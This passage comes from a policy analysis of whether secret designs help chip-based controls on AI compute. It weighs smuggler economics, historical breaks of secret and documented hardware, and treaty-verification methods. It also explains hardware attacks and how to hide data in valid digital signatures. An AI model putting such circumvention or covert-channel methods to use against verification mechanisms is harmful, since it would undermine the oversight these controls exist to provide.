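This looks like a good argument for secrecy until one allows for leaks. Suppose that there is an even chance that smugglers obtain the design as soon as the chips ship, and that *λ* is again ten. The smuggler's average success rate is then

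(½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) × *K*/*t*₀ = 0.55 *K*/*t*₀.

Publication now gives a lower rate once outsiders contribute about 0.8 times as much testing as the maker, down from nine times. Raising *λ* to a million barely changes this threshold, because the average comes mostly from the cases in which the design leaks. How reliably makers can keep a design secret may therefore matter more than how much the secret would slow a smuggler.

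The assumption of many flaws also may not hold for a small security processor. If it contains only a handful, thorough testing might remove them all, and outside review would then be worth more than the formula suggests. Testing and review wouldn't help against attacks on the enclosure, because a probe that can pass between two wires of a mesh will still fit unless the maker redesigns the mesh.

Firmware comes closer to Anderson's baseline, since repairs can continue after sale. But a smuggler has no reason to install a repair that fixes the flaw he exploits, so the verifier has to force the update by rejecting attestations from old versions.

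Dusko Pavlovic, a computer scientist, defended secrecy more generally in *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011). Modern cryptographers consider a cipher good enough if no real computer could finish the calculation that breaks it, but they still assume that the attacker will think of any attack that exists. Pavlovic finds this as unrealistic as assuming unlimited computing power, because inventing an attack is also hard work. He proposes treating security as a game of incomplete information, in which neither player knows what the other can do and each tries to learn about the other while revealing little. A defender who watches how attackers probe the system can adapt to their methods, instead of relying on a fixed defence that they can study at leisure.

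Pavlovic is right that an attack nobody has invented harms nobody, but this offers little reassurance for a chip, because one person needs to invent the attack only once. His paper is also conceptual and gives no method for calculating how hard it would be to invent an attack on a particular design. The adaptive defence he recommends needs a defender who can see the probing and respond, which is far more feasible for the verifier's server than for a chip in a smuggler's laboratory.

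### What a class break costs per chip

Smugglers compare the cost of an attack with what they can earn from it. If secrecy adds *S* to the one-off cost of finding a class break, and a smuggler uses that break on *n* chips, secrecy adds *S*/*n* to the cost of each chip.

Suppose *S* is $20 million, a hypothetical figure that is high for a search that a few dozen engineers might complete in a year or two. This comes to $40,000 per chip when spread over 500 chips, but only $1,000 per chip when spread over 20,000.

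The Financial Times investigation of July 2025 reported that a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips sold in China for up to about $489,000, roughly 50 percent more than similar servers cost in the United States. That premium of about $163,000 per server, or $20,000 per chip, gives some idea of what smugglers could afford to spend on defeating a mechanism. Prices have probably changed since, and part of the premium pays for shell companies, transport and bribes.

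| Chips diverted | Added cost per chip | Share of a $20,000 premium |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $40,000 | 200% |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | 100% |
| 5,000 | $4,000 | 20% |
| 20,000 | $1,000 | 5% |

On these numbers, secrecy would put a small smuggler out of business but barely affect a large one. At about $61,000 a chip, the billion dollars' worth of chips that the newspaper traced over three months would be around 16,000 chips. If they all carried the mechanism, spreading the whole $20 million across them would add about $1,200 per chip. Smaller smugglers could share the cost if whoever found the break sold it as a service, although that takes some trust between criminals.

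Attacks that need fresh work on each chip change the result much more. If each chip costs an amount *m* to defeat and sells at a premium *p*, the smuggler recovers *S* only after

*n* = *S* / (*p* − *m*)

chips. Suppose that opening an enclosure without destroying the chip costs $15,000. Only $5,000 of the premium is left, and it takes 4,000 chips to recover the $20 million. If opening it costs $25,000, the smuggler loses money on every chip, and diverting more of them only makes things worse. In that case it doesn't matter whether the design is secret. A government that could afford either a better-kept secret or an enclosure that took a specialist another week to open should usually buy the enclosure.

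Secrecy has one advantage for AI chips that it doesn't have for smartcards: an attacker who doesn't know where the tamper sensors are will ruin expensive chips while finding them. ENISA awards just three points in identification for an attack that takes more than 100 devices, which is reasonable for cheap cards, but a hundred B200s at the Chinese price would cost about $6 million. The smuggler might avoid this expense by practising on what ENISA calls a "sibling product", which shares the relevant features but has fewer protections or more available functions. A maker who puts the same security processor in a cheap gaming card therefore loses much of the benefit of secrecy.

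Delay is also worth more for AI chips than for most hardware. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that a generation of chips stops being useful for developing the most advanced models 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. If secrecy delays the first class break by a year, the smuggler loses a year of the limited time when the chips are most valuable. The chips still work afterwards, but they are worth less.

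### Which attackers secrecy would stop

The cost also depends on who is attacking. Ansari distinguishes between commercial companies, well-resourced groups without state backing, and states, and argues that it makes no sense to use a single standard of "tamper-proof" for all three.

Companies that want to avoid a licence fee or a reporting rule mostly attack the chip's logic, by changing weakly protected firmware or looking for mistakes in how the chip checks permissions. Ansari thinks techniques already in chips such as the H100, including signed firmware and a proper root of trust, can in principle deal with these attacks. Secrecy would stop a company that has no engineers able to study the chip and cannot buy a finished attack, but good firmware should stop that company anyway.

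Well-resourced groups can glitch a chip's voltage or extract its keys by measuring its power consumption, using equipment that anyone can buy. A smuggling network that supplies large data centres is one such group, and calculating the cost per chip is most useful against this kind of network. Secrecy could make the network's smaller deals unprofitable.

Petrie proposes spreading thousands of tiny off-switches across a chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ansari suspects that this is too few to include proper defences against glitching and power measurement. If those defences don't fit, keeping the switch design secret would be a poor substitute, because an attacker who understands one switch understands the others.

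States can strip a chip down, reconstruct its circuits and rewire them with a focused beam of ions. Ansari points out that even a rich state could hardly do this to thousands of chips one at a time. He considers a compromised supply chain the greater danger, where a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture affects a whole production run. Secrecy does little to prevent this, because the insiders who could insert the backdoor already know much of the design.

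But a state needs to reconstruct a design only once. If the reconstruction revealed a flaw in the logic, the state's engineers could turn it into a method that works without opening another chip. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne expect that a state openly breaking a treaty might have thousands of specialists look for a flaw, then use it on every chip it owned. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also warn that protection may have to withstand attackers as capable as states.

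This matters for smuggling too, because the chips are on their way to a country whose government wants them. A smuggling network that could never afford the example's $20 million to reconstruct a design might get a working attack from that government for free. Ansari's standard for states is that an attack should at least leave traces that an inspector can find later, as nuclear inspectors expect of their seals. That could work under a treaty with inspections, but it is little use against smuggling, since no American inspector will get to examine a smuggled chip in a Chinese data centre.

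## How secret designs have fared in hostile hands

Several makers have relied on secret designs in products that their opponents could buy and take apart. Some of these secrets lasted more than ten years, but one lasted less than three weeks. How long a secret lasted often had little to do with how well the maker guarded it.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was a US government chip that encrypted telephone calls but still allowed wiretaps. In 1992 AT&T announced an encryption device for ordinary telephones, and officials worried that criminals would use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed Clipper as an alternative, using a classified cipher called Skipjack, and the Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993.

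Each chip had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit package containing its serial number, the key for that call (encrypted under the chip's permanent key) and a 16-bit checksum. Police with a court order could intercept the package, get both halves of the permanent key and decrypt the call. To stop people from leaving the package out, the receiving chip decrypted nothing until it had received a valid one.

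According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the U.S. government classified the Skipjack cipher to keep foreign adversaries from learning more about good cryptography. A second purpose was to confine Skipjack to approved tamper-resistant hardware, since anyone could have implemented a public cipher in software.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the wiretap feature about a year after the announcement. The NSA had given him a prototype card with a related chip and agreed to let him publish his results. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze 1994) describes how he fed the card altered packages through its normal interface and noted which ones it accepted. A receiving chip doesn't know the sender's permanent key, so it can't tell whether the encrypted call key is genuine.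 It can check only the 16-bit checksum, which one random package in 65,536 will pass. A user could therefore try random packages on his own chip until one passed, and send that one. The other chip would accept it, but police who decrypted it would find only random bits.

Each new call key needed a fresh search. Blaze's card took about 38 milliseconds per encryption, so 65,536 attempts would take about 42 minutes. Few people would wait that long to make a phone call, but the delay matters less for an email or a stored file.

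Blaze never learned how Skipjack worked and never opened a chip. He credits Ken Shirriff with pointing out in an internet newsgroup in January 1994 that the checksum might be too short. The public outline of the system was enough to raise that suspicion, although most details were classified. A panel of experts with security clearances had examined Skipjack and found no shortcut for breaking it, but the cipher's strength did not fix the checksum. NIST (1994), the American standards agency, replied to Blaze's draft that the technology still met its basic design objective.

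### Why Skipjack stayed secret and then became public

Skipjack itself stayed secret for five years. Nobody is known to have reconstructed it from a chip in that time, so the tamper-resistant hardware may have worked well. But few people had a strong reason to try. A criminal who wanted to avoid wiretaps could buy a different device, and AT&T sold one. Walker (1994), the president of a computer security company and a former NSA employee, told a Senate subcommittee that sophisticated criminals would do so. AT&T told Garfinkel (1995), in *Big Brother Calling*, that Clipper customers were mostly government bodies. By early 1996 the company had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 telephones in the range that included Clipper models, some of them without the chip.

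Foreign buyers had little reason to want Clipper either. One of the main criticisms in Washington Technology's *White House Wants a Clipper Alternative* (1994) was that neither Americans nor foreigners could trust a classified design from an eavesdropping agency. The National Research Council thought foreign governments were highly unlikely to buy the chip for secure communications because the United States had openly announced that it could listen. Publishing Skipjack wouldn't have removed that second objection, so Clipper's failure abroad is weak evidence about the effect of secrecy alone.

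For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed people involved in the policy and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign customers did most to end it. In 1997 the European Commission rejected schemes that gave governments access to encryption keys, though France had sided with the United States. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former general counsel, told them that "nobody looked too closely" at whether foreign customers would really have refused.

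The Department of Defense announced in *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) that the NSA would release its secret Skipjack cipher so that companies could make software and smartcards compatible with the government's Fortezza encryption cards. Schneier's *The 1998 Crypto Year-in-Review* (1998) explains that the NSA wanted Fortezza in software and could get it only by declassifying the cipher.

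Outsiders made progress almost at once. Skipjack scrambles data in 32 rounds. After several hours of work, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) described an attack on a 16-round version that was faster than trying every key, in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. Three of them later extended their methods to 31 rounds, but nobody has publicly broken all 32. That margin is thin, but the cipher didn't need secrecy to protect messages. Secrecy had helped keep the cipher in hardware, and by 1998 the government no longer wanted to restrict it that way.

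### MIFARE Classic

MIFARE Classic is a contactless card for paying fares and opening doors, made by the Dutch company NXP. It was released in 1994 with a secret cipher called CRYPTO1. Anyone who wanted free travel or access to a locked building had a reason to defeat it. By 2008 the London Underground and many offices used the card, and it had 80 percent of the market, according to EDRi's *Dutch University sued to stop publishing research on chip technology* (2008).

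The design stayed publicly unknown for about 13 years. In December 2007 Karsten Nohl and two collaborators announced that they had recovered the cipher, CRYPTO1, from images of the chip's circuits. In *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, Nohl, Evans and colleagues set out to disprove the common belief in the field that recovering a cipher from hardware alone was too expensive. Their method was mostly automated, so nobody had to trace every connection by hand. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen then reconstructed CRYPTO1 independently, mainly by studying how cards and readers communicated, so guarding the chip's circuits more closely would not have stopped them.

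The cipher was weak. Its keys were only 48 bits long, short enough for an attacker to try every possible key, and the card's supposedly random numbers were predictable. In slides, Nohl (2008) estimated that a $100,000 cluster of programmable chips could try every key in 50 minutes, and that a mathematical shortcut took about 30 seconds on an ordinary PC. Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* reports that the Radboud group could record one exchange between a card and a reader and compute all the keys used in it. The group demonstrated the attack by travelling on the Underground for free.

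This was a class break, because every card used the same cipher. Giving each card its own key added little protection once a key could be extracted in seconds. NXP argued that using the algorithm in an attack still took considerable expertise, but would take little if attack software became public. It also told Out-Law, a legal news service, that some customers could not change their systems within months. Radboud had warned the company and the Dutch government in March 2008 and planned to publish in October, but NXP asked a court to block publication. *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run* (Schneier, 2008) reports that the court refused in July and blamed any damage on the sale of a faulty chip.

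Nohl concluded that obscurity adds security only in the short run, and that a lack of peer review does harm later. Here the short run lasted thirteen years, which is a long time for a commercial product. But the secrecy let NXP's customers build transport systems around a cipher that specialists would probably have rejected in its first year. The delay in exposing its weaknesses made the eventual replacement larger and more expensive.

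### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's mining limiter is a closer parallel to an AI chip mechanism, because it tried to restrict what people did with GPUs they already owned. In early 2021, Ethereum miners, who used graphics cards to earn the cryptocurrency, were buying up cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. That February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with software that recognised Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. The company kept the recognition method secret and said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and its firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

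Nvidia's limiter lasted less than three weeks. In March the company accidentally published a test driver containing internal code that switched the limiter off in some configurations, so no attacker had to discover how to bypass it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating.

From May 2021, Nvidia sold several models with a revised limiter. By August, the makers of the mining program NBMiner had found how to recover about 70 percent of a card's full speed. In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia, stole a large amount of internal data, and demanded that the company remove the limiter. In May 2022, NiceHash, which runs a mining marketplace, released software that restored full speed. It is not publicly known whether the stolen files helped.

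The revised limiter therefore held completely for about three months and partly for about a year. Once NiceHash had a method, any owner of an affected card could download it, so defeating the limiter on another card took almost no effort. Still, the limiter reduced the cards' value to miners for most of the time that it mattered, because Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, only four months after the full bypass.

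A location check should be harder to defeat than this limiter. The limiter had to detect a particular kind of calculation, and miners could keep altering the calculation until the software no longer detected it. A location check that uses a key has no similar weakness if the key stays in the chip. But a mechanism that had to distinguish forbidden AI training from permitted uses would have the same problem as the limiter. AI chips are also worth far more than gaming cards, so smugglers could spend more on defeating a mechanism than the miners did.

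### The Infineon library

In Clipper and MIFARE, outsiders found flaws that the designers had missed or accepted. Infineon, a German maker of security chips, had paid for much more checking. Its cryptographic library was secret, but accredited laboratories examined products that contained it. *EUCLEAK* (2024), by Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab, showed that the library took slightly different amounts of time to process different secret values. Someone who measured a chip's electromagnetic signals closely enough could use those differences to work out its private key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels.

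Roche broke a YubiKey, a small device that proves a user's identity at login. He prepared the attack on a programmable smartcard that used a similar Infineon chip and gave him more control. The smartcard let him learn how Infineon's cryptographic library behaved without seeing its code. ENISA's warning about sibling products refers to this kind of shortcut.

The flaw affected many kinds of chip because Infineon had used the same library in all of them, and Yubico couldn't update the YubiKeys it had already sold. But to extract a private key, an attacker still had to have the device, open it and measure it with equipment that cost roughly €11,000. Doing that much work on each chip would be a serious obstacle for a smuggler with thousands of them, and a smaller one for someone who wanted a single valuable key.

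Infineon's case weakens a common defence of secret designs, that qualified experts can review them privately. The laboratories had access that Roche lacked and still missed the flaw. Publication might have exposed it sooner, because cryptographers already knew that such operations should take the same time whatever the secret value. However, published cryptographic libraries have also had timing flaws, some of them for years.

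### Trackers in server shipments

American authorities have already used one secret mechanism against smugglers. Reuters (2025), in *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China, sources say*, reported that they had hidden location trackers in selected shipments they thought likely to be diverted. The shipments included servers from Dell and Super Micro with chips from Nvidia and AMD. In one 2024 case, the authorities put large trackers on the shipping boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging or even the servers.

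The smugglers responded by searching for the trackers. One source had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them from servers. Court papers in an American smuggling case quoted a message telling a participant to look carefully for a tracker. It is unknown how long the trackers had worked before smugglers began to look, or how many were never found.

Smugglers learned from each other that a server might contain a tracker, but they still had to find each one separately, and a search that turned up nothing couldn't prove that a server had none. This kind of secret therefore loses its value more gradually than a cipher does. The authorities can change the hiding place for the next shipment and don't need a tracker in every box, because a smuggler who knows about the practice has to unpack them all. A searcher who finds an obvious tracker may also stop before he finds a second one.

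A mechanism built into every chip wouldn't have these advantages. It would be in the same place in every chip of a given design, so a careful search of one chip would show where to find it in all of them. The trackers also required the authorities to access the shipment without the recipient's knowledge, which would be a bad way to begin an agreement with a rival state.

### Designs that have held

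IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, which banks use to protect keys, have the best public record. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge extracted a key from an older model, the IBM 4758, by sending it a series of permitted commands whose combined effect its designers hadn't foreseen. They did not attack the tamper-responsive enclosure. IBM corrected the software, and nobody has publicly reported defeating the enclosure.

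Secrecy deserves only part of the credit for this record. In the late 1990s, IBM's engineers published papers on the 4758's general construction, including how it detects tampering and erases its keys. The company withheld finer details, so an attacker knew what kind of barrier to expect but not its exact layout. That may well have discouraged attempts on an expensive device that destroys its secrets after one mistake. Bond and Clayton's attack also shows why the enclosure is a poor guide to the whole product, since customers need to know the commands and IBM could not keep those secret from them.

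Games consoles face a larger and more hostile group of owners. They stop people from running copied games, and a successful attack lets every owner of the same model do so. Sony's PlayStation 3 went on sale in November 2006, and its protection against copied games lasted until August 2010, when a USB device called PS Jailbreak defeated it. That December, a group called fail0verflow showed that a mistake in Sony's digital signatures revealed a secret signing key, which people could use to sign their own software for any PlayStation 3. The group argued that the console had lasted so long partly because Sony at first allowed owners to run the Linux operating system on it, which satisfied many of the people skilled enough to break it. Sony withdrew that option in April 2010, a few months before PS Jailbreak appeared.

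Microsoft's Xbox One resisted attack much longer. It was released in November 2013, and nobody publicly defeated its lowest layer of protection until March 2026, when Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a voltage-glitching attack on the original model. Microsoft had assumed that owners would attack the hardware, so it put the most important secrets inside the main chip and treated everything outside it, including the memory and the hard drive, as hostile.

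Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, described this design in a public talk in 2019, and the protection survived for more than six years afterwards. He left out some details, which may have helped. But the console had a developer mode that let owners run their own programs, and most of its games were available on PCs, so there was less to gain from an attack. Both consoles suggest that giving skilled owners some of what they want can delay a break. A government can't make smugglers a similar offer, because they want the forbidden chip itself.

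### The missing cases

These cases aren't a fair sample of secret designs. Researchers publish breaks because publishing builds their reputations, while criminals sell them or use them quietly, and intelligence agencies have strong reasons to keep them hidden. A secret design that works attracts little notice, particularly if nobody tries to defeat it. The TETRA police-radio ciphers stayed out of public view for more than two decades, but we can't tell from that whether anyone had broken them privately.

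The bias could make secret designs seem to fail more often or less often than they do. Suppose attackers break 40 out of 100 secret designs, a true failure rate of 40 percent. If they publicise 20 of the breaks and only five of the 60 surviving designs become well known, the failure rate in the public record is 20 out of 25, or 80 percent. If they publicise only five breaks but makers advertise 20 survivors, it is five out of 25, or 20 percent.

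For this reason, the cases can't be used to estimate the probability that a secret chip mechanism will fail within, say, three years. They are more useful for learning how failures happen, although they overrepresent the methods of academic researchers. Bribing employees and stealing designs may be common, but attackers who do so don't usually publish their methods.

### Documented designs also fail

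Judging whether secrecy caused these failures requires a comparison with designs that outsiders could study. Confidential computing is a good comparison, and it is directly relevant to chip mechanisms because it relies on attestation. A processor sets aside a protected area for a customer's program, encrypts that area's memory, and attests to the software running there. The computer's owner should not be able to read the data. Intel and AMD document much of how this works, including the memory encryption method.

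Researchers broke several versions in autumn 2025 by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. *Battering RAM*, from a team led by KU Leuven, used a board costing about $50 against Intel and AMD systems. *WireTap*, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used equipment costing under $1,000 to recover an Intel attestation key. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. Within weeks, many of the *WireTap* researchers published *TEE.fail*, a similar attack on the newer DDR5.

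The attacks exploited a weakness that Intel and AMD had accepted for the sake of speed. The encryption was deterministic, so the same data written to the same place in memory always produced the same encrypted result. Someone watching the connection could notice repetitions and gradually infer what the processor was doing. Changing the encryption with every write prevents this, but keeping track of the changes takes memory and time. Both companies consider physical attacks like these outside the scope of their products' protection.

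*TEE.fail* matters most for AI chips. It used a stolen attestation key to forge the processor's statement that a program was running in a protected area. The forgery undermined Nvidia's confidential computing for GPUs, which depends on a trustworthy processor beside the GPU, and made unprotected AI work look protected. The attack did not extract the GPU's own key, so a mechanism that relied on the GPU alone would not fail in the same way. One that also trusted the host computer's attestation might.

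Secrecy would probably have delayed these attacks only briefly, since anyone who can watch the memory connection can see the repeated patterns. Public documentation didn't prevent the attacks either, because manufacturers chose deterministic encryption for its speed despite years of warnings from outsiders. A manufacturer that excludes physical attacks from its security promises has little reason to fix the weaknesses they exploit. A chip security mechanism's promises would have to cover physical attacks, because a smuggler or rival state would have the computer in its own building.

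### How much time secrecy bought

| Mechanism | Time before a public defeat | Did the attackers learn the secret first? | Work on each further device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper's wiretap check | About 1 year | No | A new search for each call key |
| MIFARE Classic's cipher | About 13 years | Yes | Seconds on a PC |
| Nvidia's first mining limiter | Under 3 weeks | Nvidia released the bypass | Installing a driver |
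| Nvidia's revised limiter | About 3 months in part, 1 year in full | Unknown | Installing a program |
| Infineon's library | 14 years | Partly, from a similar product | Opening and measuring the device |
| Hidden trackers | Unknown | They knew to search | Searching each server |

MIFARE and Infineon have the longest periods in the table, probably because capable people were slow to examine them. Once Nohl's team and Roche began looking, they needed months or a few years. The revised mining limiter is a better guide for an AI chip, because thousands of people had a financial reason to defeat it from the day it went on sale. On that evidence, a government should expect a secret to delay well-funded smugglers for months or perhaps a year or two, with a real chance that an accident or a theft exposes it sooner.

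Even a one-year delay would cover between a quarter and just over a third of the time a generation of chips is useful for the most advanced models. But the maker can't know in advance how long the delay will last, and may not know when it has ended. The government could go on trusting a mechanism that smugglers had already defeated. Since every chip of the design would fail together, the government's count of diverted chips could be wrong by thousands before anyone noticed.

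The first premise is therefore only partly true. Secrecy can make a mechanism harder to defeat for a while, but the attackers often found a way around the secret. How much damage they could do afterwards depended on how much work each further device took. Infineon's chips and IBM's enclosures make an attacker deal with devices one at a time, and publishing the design doesn't remove that protection.

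## What a rival state must be able to check

A government loses little security by showing the design to a rival state if each device still takes separate work to defeat. It gains something only if the rival would otherwise refuse the device, which is the second premise. American policymakers mostly have China in mind, and China has already reacted to the idea of tracking features in the chips it buys.

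### China's objection to the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American export rules. In a statement quoted in English by TRT World (2025), the CAC said that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC asked Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks" and, according to Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025), to submit proof.

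The CAC named no specific flaw in the H20. It inferred a risk from what American politicians wanted and what American experts thought possible. Part of that inference had a solid basis, since Senator Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The rest was weaker because, as Transformer points out, a delay-based location check needs no kill switch or backdoor, and the Act doesn't call for either.

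Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that "would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. NVIDIA's longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, argued that built-in controls would help hackers and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. It distinguished such controls from optional monitoring software, which customers knowingly install and can manage.

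Nvidia has since moved away from part of that position. In December 2025, TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated location software as an optional update. The requirement Nvidia announced in November 2026 keeps the monitoring in software but makes it mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that Nvidia will keep its other assurances.

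A company's denial that its chips contain a kill switch is weak evidence, because a company that had secretly built one in would also deny it. In its statement, Nvidia recommends independent validation as good practice but names no outsider who had searched its chips for hidden functions.

### Security, bargaining and industrial policy

China also had reasons to complain that had little to do with security. The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. It also came just days after the two countries held trade talks in Stockholm (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice. Even if it was, it could also have given Chinese negotiators something to trade.

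Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work, as one would expect if officials feared a backdoor. But the authorities also discouraged ordinary commercial use, which helps Chinese chipmakers whether or not the H20 is safe. Transformer describes reported plans to triple China's output of AI chips in one year.

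An offer of inspection would help distinguish these motives. A government worried only about hidden functions should be reassured once its engineers have examined the chip thoroughly. One that wanted a concession would hold out for it, and one that wanted to protect its own chipmakers would find another objection. Neither Nvidia nor Washington has publicly offered China such an inspection, so the H20 case can't show whether it would have been enough.

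A treaty would also give China more to gain by accepting a mechanism. A Chinese company that refuses an H20 can buy a Chinese chip instead, though probably a slower one. If China refused a mechanism under a mutual agreement, it would also lose the ability to check American chips.

### What the rival needs to find out

Chinese engineers who examined a mechanism would want to know whether it does what its designer claims, whether it does anything else, and whether the installed unit matches the designer's description.

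Outsiders can test a security mechanism's claimed function without seeing its design. To test a location check, for example, they can place chips at known distances from a server and see whether the results are right.

Tests like this can't rule out a hidden function. Suppose a chip disables itself when it receives one particular 64-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 290 years on average to find that number. Someone reading the chip's logic might find the function in an afternoon by noticing a circuit that compares incoming numbers with a stored one.

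Checking the design isn't enough, because someone could alter a unit even if its design is flawless. Ross Anderson describes one response in *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. Under the "cut and choose" protocols that experts proposed for test-ban sensors, one party builds several devices and the other dismantles a sample of them. The builder doesn't know which devices will be dismantled, so it risks being caught if it rigs any of them.

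The chance that a random inspection misses every rigged sensor depends on how many the builder rigs. If 10 out of 100 sensors are rigged and the inspector dismantles 20 at random, the chance of missing all the rigged ones is about 9.5 percent. If only one is rigged, the chance of missing it is 80 percent. Sampling therefore suits large numbers of chips better than a few vital sensors. If 1 percent of the chips in a very large fleet were altered, a state that examined 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), although its engineers would still have to recognise the alteration.

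### Host and inspector

Arms-control specialists divide these checks between two parties. The host, the state where the equipment operates, certifies the equipment by checking that it will reveal no secrets beyond those the treaty allows. The inspector authenticates the equipment by checking that its readings are true.

In a mutual agreement about AI chips, each state would be both host and inspector. When an American mechanism is in a Chinese data centre, China is the host and worries about spying and kill switches. When the same mechanism is in an American data centre, China is the inspector and has to trust reports from a device that its rival designed, built and houses. China would then fear a hidden override that makes American chips report less computing than they do. Public debate about backdoors is almost entirely about chips in Chinese data centres, but China may need to know the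 design even more when the chips are in American ones.

### Sensors in a rival's test site

Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, spent years on a similar problem. Under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union would each have placed seismic sensors at the other's test sites. Anderson writes that each sensor would sit in a steel tube, in a drill hole filled with concrete. The assembly would be so solid that the sensors themselves would probably detect tampering, and inspectors could also make surprise visits.

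The data still had to leave through the host's territory. A host that had tested a bomb could replace the recording with one from a quiet day, so the sensor had to authenticate its messages. It could add an expected pattern to each reading and encrypt the two together, so that an altered message would no longer decrypt to the pattern.

But then the host would see only unreadable numbers leaving one of its most secret sites, and could not tell whether they were seismic readings or something else the underground device had picked up. The host therefore insisted on reading every message, but the inspector still required that the host be unable to forge any.

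With an ordinary cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, they couldn't both have what they wanted. A host who had the key in advance could forge readings. A host who got it only after each message had gone out would discover a leak too late. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how a cipher with two different keys solves this problem, which he called message authentication without secrecy:

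1. The sensor adds a fixed pattern to its reading. In Simmons's example, the reading is 48 bits long and the pattern is 16 zeros.
2. The sensor encrypts all 64 bits with a secret key.
3. The host decrypts the result with the other key, which it has held from the beginning. It checks that the message contains only what it expected, then passes on the encrypted version.
4. The inspector decrypts this version too and accepts the reading if it ends in 16 zeros.

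The host can't work out the encryption key from the decryption key. If it sends a random number, the inspector has a 2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴, or one in 65,536, chance of accepting it. Sixteen zeros would be too few in practice, because the host could privately decrypt random numbers until one ended in 16 zeros, much as Blaze found packages that passed Clipper's checksum, although the other 48 bits would probably be nonsense.

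Anderson adds that a state embarrassed by a genuine message could claim that one of its officials had defected and used the secret key to forge it. The sensor package therefore had to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it.

Simmons described a more complete scheme in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). It links two or more authentication channels, and each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. In a simple version, each state would supply its own signing unit, and a reading would count only if it carried both signatures. Neither state could then forge a reading alone, and the host could still read all the data. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but he assumed that the equipment collecting the data was sound and that any cheating would involve the data. The scheme therefore doesn't establish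 whether the hardware itself is sound, which is the first thing a state would ask about a rival's chip.

Authentication became a routine part of test-ban monitoring. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key methods, which let every member check the data. By 1999, when *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* was published, the rules for the treaty's monitoring network required stations to authenticate their data in order to be certified.

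### Messages hidden in valid signatures

Simmons also found that reading every message wasn't enough to protect the host. Suppose the sensor secretly has two encryption keys, and the host's decryption key turns the output of either one back into the same reading. The sensor uses one key to send a hidden 0 and the other to send a hidden 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the reading it expected and forwards the message. The inspector encrypts the reading with both keys, sees which result matches the message and learns the hidden bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

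In this version, each hidden bit weakens authentication by one bit. With one hidden bit, the inspector accepts twice as many encrypted messages, so a forger's chance of success rises from one in 65,536 to one in 32,768. Some digital signatures can carry more hidden bits without weakening authentication, because they contain a random number that the signer may choose freely.

Simmons used a scheme by Taher ElGamal as an example. The signer publishes a prime number *p*, a number *ω* and

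*k* = *ω*ᵘ (mod *p*),

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*, and *u* is the signer's secret key. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random number *r*, computes *x* = *ω*ʳ (mod *p*), and finds the *y* that satisfies

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1).

The signature is the pair *x* and *y*. Anyone can check it by confirming that *ω*ᵐ equals *k*ˣ*x*ʸ (mod *p*). To hide a message *m*\*, the signer uses it in place of *r*. An accomplice who knows *u* can then recover it:

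*m*\* = (*m* − *ux*) / *y* (mod *p* − 1).

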